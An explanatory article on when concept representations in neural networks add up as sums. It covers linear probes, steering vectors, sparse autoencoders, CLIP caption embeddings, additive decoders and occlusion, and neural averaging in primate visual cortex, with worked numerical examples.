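# When concept representations in neural networks add up, and when they do not

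## What does it mean for concept representations to add up?

If a neural network's internal representations compose additively, the vector for a picture of a red square equals a fixed vector for "red", plus a fixed vector for "square", plus a baseline common to all the pictures. Many tools for inspecting and controlling language and vision models rely on some version of this assumption. It holds surprisingly well in some cases but fails in ordinary ones, such as a picture in which one object covers part of another or a sentence containing "not". A tool that relies on it may then give wrong answers without any visible sign of error.

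### Activations and the tools that work on them

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, and passes it to the next. These lists are the network's *activations*. Each list is a vector, so it can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The network's final output is usually called an *embedding*. CLIP, a much-studied model from OpenAI, computes one embedding for an image and one for a caption, and its training brings the embeddings of matching pairs close together.

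A *concept vector* is a direction in this space that researchers take to represent one concept, such as "red" or "French". The simplest way to find one is to average the activations for inputs that have the concept, then subtract the average for inputs that lack it.

A *linear probe* is a classifier that learns to detect a concept from activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A *steering vector* is added to the activations while the model runs, to push its behaviour towards a concept. Researchers use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) to look for concept vectors without labels. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it also learns. People work out what a direction stands for by looking at the inputs that activate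 it. The best-known example is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts that strengthening this direction steered the model's text towards the bridge.

Behind all of these tools is the *linear representation hypothesis*. Lee and colleagues trace its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who put it this way: networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it as a sum:

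x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here x is the activation, each v is a vector of length one for a single concept, and each a is a number for how strongly that concept is present, usually zero. If this is right, and the vectors are close to perpendicular, the tools should more or less work. The inner product of x with v₁ (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) is roughly a₁, which is all a probe needs. Adding more v₁ to x raises a₁ and leaves the other numbers nearly unchanged, which is the goal of steering. An SAE is a direct attempt to recover the v's and the a's. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of steering and related methods, treats the hypothesis as the foundation of the whole approach.

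The number of concepts may exceed the number of dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions can contain only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network that stores its concepts along such nearly perpendicular directions holds them in *superposition*. This causes *interference*, an error in reading or using one concept because its direction overlaps with that of another active concept.

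Lee and colleagues found two new papers that mentioned the hypothesis by name in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and a large share of this work assumes the hypothesis in order to justify a method. They separate a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which is a counterexample to the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute because it allows for features that aren't directions. Whether a concept appears to be a direction also depends heavily on how it is defined. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black against white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name the model, the layer,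 the concept and the data.

### The additive formula

Suppose the inputs vary in two respects, colour and shape, and write f(a, b) for the activation that the network computes for colour a and shape b. The representation is additive if

f(a, b) = baseline + u_a + v_b

where u_a depends only on the colour and v_b only on the shape. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, give an equivalent condition that does not require knowing the parts: the difference between two activations must not depend on what the two inputs share. Red square minus blue square must equal red circle minus blue circle. (The famous word-vector arithmetic with "king" and "queen" is the same condition.)

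Whatever the formula leaves over is the *interaction term*. When each concept is simply present or absent, it is

interaction = f(a, b) − f(a) − f(b) + f(neither)

where f(a) is the activation for an input with only the first concept and f(neither) the activation for an input with none. The representation is additive exactly when this comes to zero. Here are two imaginary networks with activations only two numbers long:

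| Input | Additive network | Network with an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| neither red nor square | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| red, not square | (5, 2) | (5, 2) |
| square, not red | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| red and square | (6, 4) | (6, 7) |

The baseline is (2, 1) in both networks. Red alone adds (3, 1) and square alone adds (1, 2), so the additive prediction for a red square is (6, 4). The additive network matches this prediction: (6, 4) − (5, 2) − (3, 3) + (2, 1) = (0, 0). The same calculation gives (0, 3) in the other network, which means that red and square together add (0, 3) beyond their separate contributions.

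We have to subtract the baseline because every activation already contains it. Adding the red activation to the square one gives (8, 5), which exceeds the right answer by (2, 1) because it includes the baseline twice. In a real network, the baseline need not be zero. Trager and colleagues point out that the zero vector has no special meaning in these spaces; for instance, it isn't the embedding of an empty text.

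The parts are not unique, because adding (1, 1) to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector leaves all the sums unchanged. A vector for "red" therefore has meaning only relative to a reference point. This can be the "neither" input, as in the table, or the mean of all the activations, with the colour vectors summing to zero and the shape vectors likewise. If it is the mean, the "red" vector represents how red things differ from the average thing in the set, so a different set would give a different vector. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024) works out the general case, in which any set of activations splits uniquely into a mean, a contribution from each factor, and interactions among pairs, triples and so on. For two concepts that are each present or absent, the pair term is a quarter of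 the expression above, up to sign, so whether a representation is additive does not depend on which of the two reference points is used.

Authors also use different kinds of sum. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use a plain sum, in which the vectors for "dogs" and "jump" add up to the vector for "dogs jump", because in their cases a concept is either fully present or absent. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, allow each concept vector a positive weight. This is a looser requirement, because if the weights may change from one combination to the next, the representation of a red square can contain twice as much "red" as that of a red circle and still count as a sum. Both kinds of sum require concept vectors to have lengths, since, as Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) stress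 in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, one cannot add directions until each has a magnitude.

An average is also a weighted sum, and it is easy to mistake for a plain one. The average of the red activation and the square activation is (4, 2.5). The weights add up to one, so the average includes the baseline once, as it should, but it includes each concept at only half strength. Subtracting the baseline leaves (2, 1.5), which points in the same direction as the full sum, (4, 3). Cosine similarity, the most common way of comparing embeddings, depends only on the angle between two vectors, so after centring it cannot distinguish the average from the full sum.

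### Additive, readable, steerable

People tend to run together three claims about a representation:

- **Additivity:** the activation for a combination is the baseline plus one fixed vector per part.
- **Linear readability:** a linear probe can tell from the activation whether the concept is present.
- **Additive effects:** pushing the activations along two concept vectors at once changes the model's behaviour by the sum of the changes that each push makes alone.

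Additivity and readability are properties of the activations, whereas additive effects depend on how later layers process them. Those layers are not linear, so even perfectly additive activations do not guarantee additive effects. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish the *formation* of a representation from its *use*, and complain that the literature often takes evidence for one as evidence for the other.

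Readability does not imply additivity, and the second network in the table is enough to show it. To detect red, check whether the first number is above 4. To detect square, check whether the second number is above 2.5. Both probes are right on all four inputs, and yet the interaction is (0, 3). A probe needs only to get each input on the correct side of a line; how far over the line it lands makes no difference to the score. But the distance matters a lot to anyone who wants *the* vector for "square". Making an input square adds (1, 2) if the input isn't red and (1, 5) if it is. The usual recipe, the difference between averages, returns (1, 3.5), which is wrong in both cases. (With a strong enough interaction a probe can even read exclusive-or features such as "red or square but not both", which is impossible when the four activations are additive.)

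Stein and colleagues found the same gap in a real model. They used several unsupervised methods to extract concept vectors from CLIP embeddings of pictures of single objects in three colours and three shapes. They then trained a linear model to recognise a composite such as "red sphere" from an image's scores on the separate concepts. One method, a form of matrix factorisation, produced vectors that did well on the usual test of a concept vector, which is distinguishing images with the concept from images without it (an average AUROC of 0.907, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). On the composites, their average precision was only 0.78, while vectors made by averaging labelled images were near-perfect. So the embeddings could support composition, but the factorisation vectors composed badly even though they detected single concepts well.

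Linear probes can also fail when an activation is an exact sum of concept vectors, as Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Suppose there are m possible concepts, at most k of them active at once. A nonlinear decoder can recover them all from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k), while linear probes need a number at least proportional to (k²/log k) log(m/k). Doubling k roughly doubles the dimensions needed for the nonlinear decoder and nearly quadruples them for linear probes. For a range of sizes between the two, the activation is still an exact sum, and linear probes fail only because the concepts interfere with one another.

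Their analysis also shows that a probe for one concept has to be nearly perpendicular to the concept vectors of the others, though the concept vectors may overlap among themselves. In the additive network, red's vector (3, 1) and square's vector (1, 2) are far from perpendicular. If one uses (3, 1) itself as the probe for red, after subtracting the baseline, it returns 10 for a red thing and 5 for a square thing that isn't red. The weights (0.4, −0.2) return 1 for red and 0 for square, so the best vector for detecting red is different from the vector that red contributes.

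Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length. Suppose someone doubles the first number in every activation and halves every weight that later multiplies it. The network's outputs stay the same, but the first number in the vector for red doubles, from (3, 1) to (6, 1), while the first number in the probe for red halves, from (0.4, −0.2) to (0.2, −0.2). A high probe score is therefore weak grounds for using the probe's weights to steer. Wattenberg and Viégas cite several studies in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour differed from the best vector for changing it.

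### Measuring additivity

The most common score is R², the share of variance that a reconstruction explains. To compute it, we estimate the parts, add them up, divide the total squared error by the total squared distance of the true vectors from their mean, and subtract the result from one. R² can be high even when the interaction is large. For the second network in the table, the best additive fit has an R² of 0.93, although the interaction, (0, 3), is nearly as long as the contribution of red, (3, 1). R² is still high because the fit spreads the error over all four inputs and misses each by only 0.75.

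A harder test is to hold out a combination, estimate the parts from the rest, and predict the missing vector. With the red square held out, the prediction is (6, 4) and the truth is (6, 7), so the error is now the full 3. Retrieval is stricter in another way, since it requires the prediction to be closer to the right item than to any other. It fails here because the nearest of the four activations to (6, 4) is (5, 2), the red thing that isn't square. The same four vectors can give both an R² of 0.93 and a failed retrieval, so it matters which measure a result is based on.

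None of these numbers means much without a baseline. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) reconstructed CLIP's embeddings of two-object captions by adding a vector for each object, and got an R² of 0.92. The same kind of network with random weights got 0.69, and random vectors got 0.01. Most of the 0.92 was therefore available before training, presumably because captions with a word in common share part of their input, and even random weights carry some of that overlap through to the output. The gap was larger for retrieval, where CLIP scored 0.97 and the untrained network scored 0.42.

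The other standard control is to shuffle the labels, so that each embedding gets the concepts of some other input, and rerun the procedure. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) did this in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, using 2,458 sentences from a dialogue dataset, labelled from a list of 47 concepts such as "location" and "genre". They averaged the embeddings for each combination of concepts, held out one combination at a time, and predicted it from the others. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings was 0.94 for Llama, Meta's language model, and 0.78 for SBERT, a smaller model for sentence embeddings. But with shuffled labels Llama still scored 0.82 while SBERT fell to 0.49, so SBERT beat its control by 0.29 and Llama by only 0.12. SBERT also did slightly better at retrieval. The right combination was among the five nearest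 to the prediction 59% of the time for SBERT and 52% for Llama.

The most extreme case in their data is BERT, an older language model from Google, before training. Its cosine similarity was 0.9884 with the true labels and 0.9882 with shuffled ones, because the embeddings were nearly all alike and any guess near their mean would score well. After two million training steps, the true-label score had fallen to 0.954, but the shuffled score had fallen further, to 0.909. Judged by the gap between the two scores, training produced an additive structure that wasn't there before. Retrieval improved only slightly, with the right combination among the five nearest 44% of the time before training and 48% after.

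## When does the sum work, and why?

Researchers first found additive structure in vectors for single words. A short derivation explains it by showing that adding vectors multiplies probabilities. The same reasoning explains much of the later evidence from sentences and from CLIP.

### Word vectors

In 2013, researchers at Google trained a small network called skip-gram on news text. Skip-gram learns a vector for each word, and its only task is to predict which words occur near a given word. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, found that the sum of two such vectors is often close to the vector of a sensible third word. "Vietnam" + "capital" came out nearest to Hanoi, and "Czech" + "currency" nearest to the koruna. For "Russian" + "river", the four nearest entries were Moscow, Volga River, upriver and Russia.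 (The researchers had merged common phrases such as "Volga River" into single entries.)

The training objective explains why this works. Write v_a for the vector of word a. Each possible neighbour c has a second vector, t_c, and the network's probability of finding c near a is

p(c | a) = exp(t_c · v_a) / Z_a

where the dot is the inner product and Z_a is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms, t_c · v_a is log p(c | a) plus a constant. The inner product of t_c with v_a + v_b is therefore log p(c | a) + log p(c | b) plus a constant. So if we feed the sum into the network as though it were a word, we get

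p(c | a + b) ∝ p(c | a) × p(c | b)

This product is large only for neighbours that are likely to appear near both words, so addition acts like AND. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "Kremlin" has a probability of 0.02 near "Russian" and 0.0001 near "river", that "bank" has these probabilities swapped, and that "Caspian" has 0.01 near each. The sum makes "Caspian" fifty times as likely as either of the others. "Volga River" appears near similar words, so its vector should be close to the sum.

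That last step is informal, and the product isn't quite right. If a and b occur independently of each other given c, Bayes' rule says that the probability of c near both is proportional to p(c | a) × p(c | b) / p(c), where p(c) is the overall frequency of c. The plain sum counts that frequency twice. Subtracting a vector that predicts the overall frequencies would fix this, just as subtracting the baseline does in the formula for a red square. The AND rule also fails for names like "Boston Globe", a newspaper. Mikolov and colleagues gave such phrases their own vectors.

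Skip-gram is close to linear by design, so some additivity is unsurprising. Modern networks are far less linear, but vector arithmetic often still works in them. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives an analogy test to networks trained on short sequences of numbers. For example, the embedding of 2 1 7, minus that of 3 1 0, plus that of 3 5 0, should be closest to the embedding of 2 5 7. The nearest embedding was the right one 99.2% of the time. The proposed explanation is that each embedding is a sum of vectors, one for each number in its position.

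Results for large language models are less consistent. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests word analogies on their activations, using a second network to describe the resulting vector in words. At one token position in Llama-3.3-70B, the description named the target word 95.3% of the time even when it mentioned neither of the words whose vectors went into the sum. At the same position in the other models, the descriptions rarely named the target.

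### Sentences, film ratings and suffixes

Guo and colleagues, whose leave-one-out test showed a clearer margin over the shuffled control for SBERT than for Llama, also ran a preliminary test for alignment between concepts and embeddings. They looked for a weighted sum of the concept labels and a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers that rise and fall together from sentence to sentence. For SBERT and OpenAI's embedding model, the true labels gave clearly higher correlations than shuffled ones. This is evidence only that the concepts can be read linearly from the embeddings. OpenAI's model did about as well as SBERT on the leave-one-out test, which bears on additivity. Its cosine similarity was 0.78, against 0.49 for shuffled labels, and the right combination was among the nearest five 57% of the time, against 4% for shuffled labels.

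They then repeated the test at each layer of SBERT:

| Layer | Cosine, true labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | Gap | Right combination in nearest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.889 | 0.781 | 0.108 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.858 | 0.082 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.830 | 0.111 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.941 | 0.827 | 0.114 | 62% |
| 6 (last) | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.290 | 59% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that additivity builds up through the layers and then drops abruptly at the last one, perhaps because that layer specialises in the training task. The evidence for that drop is weak. The raw cosine falls at the last layer, but the shuffled score falls much further, so the gap between them is widest there. Retrieval also falls, from 66% to 59%, but this only returns it to where it started.

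Their highest scores come from data on users of a film-rating site. They computed an embedding for each of 6,040 users from the films they had rated, averaged these within 14 groups (two genders and seven age bands), and predicted each group's embedding from the other 13. The cosine similarity between predicted and actual embeddings was 0.97, and the prediction was closest to the right group 94% of the time. This is an easy case, because averaging over hundreds of people removes most individual differences, and TransE, the method that produced the embeddings, works by adding vectors. Word2vec skip-gram embeddings did much worse on words built from a root and several suffixes, such as "weightily" from "weight", "y" and "ly", with a cosine similarity of 0.44, which was better than every shuffled run but still low.

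The concept vectors left some error unexplained in all the sentence models. Guo and colleagues can't say how much of it comes from real interaction between concepts, because flaws in their labels also cause errors. For example, a theatre's name also reveals its location, so two supposedly separate concepts overlap. A concept missing from the list would also cause errors.

### Captions in CLIP

Trager and colleagues looked for additive structure in CLIP's caption embeddings. They took captions pairing every attribute in a set with every object in another, and computed an "ideal word" for each attribute and each object. The ideal word for "green" is the average embedding of the green captions minus the average over all the captions. The best additive fit to the embeddings represents each caption as the overall average plus the ideal words for its colour and its object.

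Trager and colleagues explain why the fit should be good with an argument similar to the one for skip-gram. In CLIP, the inner product of a caption embedding and an image embedding represents the logarithm of a probability, up to a constant. If the caption embedding is a colour part plus an object part, the probability is a colour factor times an object factor. They prove that the reverse also holds, as long as the image embeddings span the whole space. So the caption embeddings are additive exactly when colour and object are independent given the image, under the model's probabilities. This means that how much better "red" fits a picture than "blue" must not depend on whether the next word in the caption is "car" or "house".

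The sums are useful in practice. On MIT-States, a set of photographs labelled with an attribute and an object, comparing each image with 28,175 full captions picked the right pair 7.7% of the time. Replacing the captions with sums built from just 360 ideal words raised this to 11.5%. Using embeddings of the actual words instead, taken from captions that mention only the attribute or only the object, gave 10.0%. On a set of shoe photographs, ideal words were again more accurate than actual words (10.8% to 8.4%), but full captions were the most accurate (12.4%).

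Averaging can also remove an unwanted concept. When CLIP classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, it was 14.9 points less accurate on its worst combination of hair colour and gender than it was overall. Averaging the caption embeddings over gender cut the gap to 1.6 points.

Good classification is only weak evidence of additivity, though. Trager and colleagues also prove that the additive fit gives the same label as the original embeddings whenever the value the model scores highest for each concept doesn't depend on the other concepts. This condition is much looser than independence, and embeddings with large interaction terms can meet it.

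### Does generalisation require a sum?

A model that can recognise familiar concepts in unfamiliar combinations may have no choice but to represent them additively. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove a version of this claim. They take a fixed network and several concepts with two values each, and train one linear probe per concept on only some of the combinations. The training set can be one combination plus those that differ from it in a single concept, or any set of just over half the combinations. They then require three things:

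- Every combination has a region of the space that the probes would assign to it.
- Probes trained on any permitted set classify all the combinations correctly.
- The probes give identical probabilities whichever permitted set they were trained on.

If the probes learn by gradient descent with the usual cross-entropy loss, the embeddings must be exactly additive. Changing one concept must also move the embedding at right angles to the movement for any other concept.

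The two imaginary networks from the previous section show why. In both, the activation is (2, 1) for an input that is neither red nor square, (5, 2) for red alone and (3, 3) for square alone. A red square gives (6, 4) in the additive network and (6, 7) in the other. Suppose we train a probe for red on the first three inputs. Because a straight line can separate them, gradient descent with this loss approaches the line with the widest margin. The resulting probe computes twice the first number minus the second, and classifies an input as red if the result is above 5.5. The additive network's red square scores 8, so the probe classifies it correctly. The other network's red square scores 5, so the probe misclassifies it, even though a different probe could classify all four inputs correctly.

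Additivity is not enough by itself. Suppose we train the red probe for the additive network on every input except the square that isn't red. The widest-margin probe now computes three times the first number plus the second, with a threshold of 12. The missing input, (3, 3), scores exactly 12, so the probe can't classify it. This happens because red's vector, (3, 1), and square's vector, (1, 2), are not perpendicular. In the same setting, Uselis and colleagues show that additivity and perpendicularity together are sufficient.

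The theorem depends on the requirement of identical probabilities. Without it, the paper constructs embeddings on which linear probes are perfect but R² is as low as 0.32. No real model meets the requirement exactly, and the theorem does not establish how additive a model must be if it generalises fairly well. The paper also proves that linear probes can be right on every combination only if the space has at least as many dimensions as there are concepts. A network that holds its concepts in superposition has fewer dimensions than concepts, so linear probes must fail on some combinations. They can still do well if those combinations rarely occur.

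Uselis and colleagues then measured how close real vision models come. They tested CLIP, Google's similar SigLIP models and Meta's DINO models, which learn from images without captions. The datasets varied up to seven properties of a single object or scene, such as shape, size, position and background. R² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for an untrained network. This test is stricter than most because they first kept only the part of each embedding that the probes use, then *whitened* it, rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance. Otherwise, one strong concept can hide the failure of another. In one example, a representation with no information about the second of two concepts had an R² of 0.991 before whitening and 0.564 after.

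Vectors for different concepts were also close to perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the untrained network. Models with a higher R² were better at recognising held-out combinations, whether the probes were trained on a tiny fraction of the combinations or nearly all of them. This is a correlation across models, so better training might improve both without one causing the other.

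About half the variance remains unexplained. The paper reports that this remainder is spread over many directions and interprets the spread as a sign that the remainder has no structure. I would expect the same spread from real interactions, because one of the datasets has 68 animals and 64 backgrounds, and a separate interaction for each pairing would need many directions.

### The vectors have to be the right ones

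Everything so far has relied on averages of labelled inputs. Vectors found without labels can compose badly even when the embeddings are additive. For example, Stein and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, to CLIP embeddings of bird photographs. One direction matched white birds and another matched small birds, but the images that best matched their sum were not small white birds.

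Stein and colleagues trace such failures to the way concepts group into attributes. When they average labelled examples to get a vector for each concept, colour vectors are roughly perpendicular to shape vectors but not to one another. Measured from their common mean, the vectors for red, green and blue add up to zero, which three perpendicular vectors can't do. PCA wrongly makes all its directions perpendicular, even those within an attribute. Clustering and dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, don't make the vectors for different attributes perpendicular, as they should be.

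Their remedy, Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), looks for one whole attribute at a time. It searches for a subspace in which the embeddings form tight, well-separated clusters, alternating between assigning embeddings to clusters and adjusting the subspace. The cluster centres become the concept vectors. CCE then removes that subspace from all the embeddings and repeats the search on what is left, so the next attribute must be perpendicular to the last. The user has to choose the number of attributes and the number of concepts in each.

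The table gives the average precision on their test of recognising composites such as "red sphere":

| Source of the vectors | Single objects (CLIP) | Birds (CLIP) | True and false statements (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled averages | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| PCA | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| Clustering | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| CCE | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |

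CCE matches the labelled averages on simple rendered objects, but is no better than older methods on birds and statements. It does better on other measures: its vectors are closer to the labelled averages on all three datasets (cosine similarities of 0.99, 0.77 and 0.80, against 0.75, 0.72 and 0.69 for the best rival), and their weighted sums reconstruct the embeddings with less error than those of any other unsupervised method. So better extraction recovers some of the missing additivity. But the labelled averages themselves reach only 0.625 on the statements, which suggests that extraction is not the whole problem.

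### Conditions that favour a sum

The derivations for skip-gram and CLIP both involve independence, and an experiment with small language models tests its role directly. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, generated sequences from five hidden processes. Each token combined the outputs of all five, but the network received only an arbitrary number from 0 to 431 that didn't show the separate outputs. Tracking the joint state of the five processes takes 242 dimensions. Tracking each process in its own two-dimensional subspace takes only ten, and loses nothing if the processes are independent given the tokens. Before training, covering 95% of the variance in the activations took about 100 dimensions. After training, it took 11, in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Larger networks with room for the joint state behaved similarly.

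The researchers then broke the independence by replacing some tokens with random ones. Separate tracking now made the predictions worse, but the networks still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They expanded into more dimensions only later, and mainly when there was a lot of noise. Networks of this kind therefore seem to start with a sum and add interactions when the training data favor them, so an additive representation doesn't prove that the concepts are independent in the world.

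Independence also helps explain why the cleanest results come from pictures of one object. In a picture of a red car beside a blue house, "red" goes with "car" and "blue" with "house", so colour and object are not independent given the image. Trager and colleagues showed that additivity is equivalent to this kind of independence. Their result does not settle whether a sum can still record which colour goes with which object.

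For the sum to work, words also need to keep their literal meanings. Trager and colleagues gave an image generator the prompt "a photo of a green house", and the word "house" changed what "green" meant. They then computed an ideal word for "green" from captions about several objects and added it to the ideal word for "house". Given this sum, the generator drew houses that were green in colour. The sum represents the literal meaning, so it is wrong when the phrase means something else.

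Finally, the training data have to contain enough different combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers from scratch on pairs of concepts, varying the number of values per concept, the number of combinations and the number of images. The classifiers handled new combinations better when trained on more values and more combinations, but not when trained on more images of the same combinations. With little variety, the networks relied on spurious features. With moderate variety, they learned features that distinguished the concepts but did not add up. They learned additive representations only when variety was high.

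Uselis and colleagues prove that if a representation is additive, two combinations per value are enough to determine the rest. The embedding of a blue square, for instance, is that of a blue circle plus that of a red square minus that of a red circle. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, 200 of the 10,000 combinations determine all the others, as long as they link every colour and shape into one chain. To become additive, a network must see many more combinations during training, and web data may not provide them. In LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, most adjective-noun pairs never occur, and plausible ones such as "melted apple" are rare or absent.

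## What happens when one object hides another?

If two balls hang side by side in front of a black wall, the picture of both equals, pixel by pixel, the sum of the pictures of each ball alone. This stops being true once one ball moves in front of the other. Since the input isn't additive under occlusion, it is a good case for asking whether a network's representation can be additive anyway.

### Pictures as sums of objects

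A *decoder* is a network that turns a short description of a scene, such as the positions of two balls, into an image. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study decoders of the form

image = g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂) + …

where z₁ is a list of numbers describing the first object and g₁ draws that object as a full-size image. They call such a decoder *additive*. Each g can be highly nonlinear, and only the last step has to be a sum.

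Researchers usually train a decoder together with an encoder, which computes the description from the image, and require only that the decoder's output match the image. Many different descriptions usually meet this requirement. For two balls that move up and down, the encoder could store the sum of their heights in one number and the difference in another, and a flexible decoder could still reproduce the images perfectly. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that if the real images and the decoder are both additive and the reconstruction is perfect, each learned block of numbers describes exactly one object. The training needs no labels, and the objects' positions may depend on one another.

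The proof requires that different descriptions of an object give different drawings, and that any training scene can be changed gradually into any other without leaving the training set. The drawing must also be sufficiently nonlinear. If every pixel were a linear function of the two heights, it would also be a linear function of their sum and difference, and both descriptions would give an additive decoder. Drawings of balls don't have this problem because a pixel lights up when a ball reaches it and goes dark again when the ball has passed.

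Additive decoders can also draw combinations that were absent from training. Once g₁ is right for every height of the first ball, and g₂ for every height of the second, their sum is right for every pair of heights. Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on pictures in which the two balls never both appeared in the upper half. In a typical run, the additive decoder could draw both balls high and an unrestricted decoder couldn't. On such unseen pictures, the correlation between the learned numbers and the true heights averaged 0.895 with the additive decoder and 0.737 with the other. (A few of the ten additive runs went badly wrong, which lowered the average.)

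Some of the new combinations make no sense. If the first ball is sometimes at position 1 with the second at position 2, and sometimes the reverse, the decoder can also put both balls at position 1. For their experiment with balls that move in two dimensions, Lachapelle and colleagues removed every picture in which one ball hid part of the other.

### Why a sum cannot hide anything

Pictures in which one object hides another had to be removed because an additive decoder can't draw them. Suppose object A stays still while object B moves in front of it. The description of A hasn't changed, so g_A, the part of the decoder that draws A, produces the same image as before. Some of A's pixels should now disappear, but the decoder only adds B's image to A's.

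Suppose an image is a strip of five pixels with a background brightness of 0. Object A is two pixels wide with brightness 3, and object B is two pixels wide with brightness 5. B is always in front.

| | B at pixels 4–5 | B at pixels 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| A at pixels 1–2 | 3 3 0 5 5 | 3 3 5 5 0 |
| A at pixels 2–3 | 0 3 3 5 5 | 0 3 5 5 0 |

The objects overlap only in the bottom right strip. If the images were additive, that strip would equal the bottom left plus the top right minus the top left, which is 0 3 8 5 0. The true strip has 5 in the middle instead of 8, so the interaction term is −3 there, which is the hidden part of A with a minus sign, and zero everywhere else. More training can't fix this error, because an additive decoder that draws the other three strips correctly will always get this one wrong.

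The best additive fit to all four strips still has an R² of 0.96, because only one pixel is involved.

Some images that aren't sums can be turned into sums. Stacked colour filters, for example, multiply the light that passes through them, so the logarithm of the brightness is additive. Lachapelle and colleagues note that their theorems still apply if the transformation is known and reversible. No such rescaling of the pixels works for opaque objects. Without B, the middle pixel is 3 if A is there and 0 if it isn't, but with B in front, the pixel is 5 either way. Whatever reversible function we apply to the brightness, A still changes the pixel only when B is absent.

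Lachapelle and colleagues prove that smooth decoders in which each pixel depends on only one object at a time are always additive. These decoders therefore can't produce occlusion either, even though the one-object condition sounds like a description of it.

### Masks let objects compete

Many systems that learn to represent objects separately use a *masked* decoder instead. For each object, it draws an image and also computes a score for every pixel. With two objects, the final brightness of a pixel is

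(e^s_A · p_A + e^s_B · p_B) / (e^s_A + e^s_B)

where p_A is the brightness that A's drawing has at that pixel and s_A is A's score there. Suppose that in the middle pixel A has a score of 1 and B has a score of 6. B then gets 99.3% of the weight, and the brightness is 4.99, almost exactly B's own. If B moves away, its score at that pixel falls and A reappears.

A's drawing and A's scores still depend only on A. The top and bottom of the fraction are both sums over objects, so the objects interact only through the division. If one score is much higher than the other, the pixel shows only the front object. If the scores are equal, the pixel's value is the average of the two drawings, which is 4 in this example.

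The division also means that the theorems don't cover masked decoders. Lachapelle and colleagues hope the additive case helps explain why these decoders separate objects so well in practice, but they leave the analysis of masks to future work.

### Neurons that average

A network that processes images doesn't have to reproduce these problems. It could represent a half-hidden ball as a whole ball, so that the objects' representations add up again, or it could combine objects non-additively even when they are far apart. Neuroscientists have long studied the second possibility in monkeys. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (Tripp, 2016) describes a 2005 experiment by Zoccolan, Cox and DiCarlo on the inferotemporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. When the monkeys saw two objects, most responses were close to the average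 of the responses to each object alone, and well below the sum.

Researchers usually plot the response to the pair against the sum of the two single responses and fit a line. A slope of 1 means that the responses add, and a slope of 0.5 means that they average. The monkey neurons had a slope of about 0.55. In *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain*, Mocz, Jeong and colleagues (2023) scanned the brains of ten people looking at bicycles, couches, guitars and shoes, and found a slope of 0.56 in the corresponding human region.

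A cell's response to two objects isn't always an average of its responses to each. Bao and Tsao (2018), in *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, recorded from monkey brain regions that specialise in faces or bodies. Depending on the objects, their positions and their contrast, a cell's response could be a weighted average or could reflect only one object. Bao and Tsao explain both patterns by *divisive normalisation*, in which a neuron's input is divided by the total activity of its neighbours. This is much like the masked decoder's fraction, which can also give anything from an average to a result determined by one object alone.

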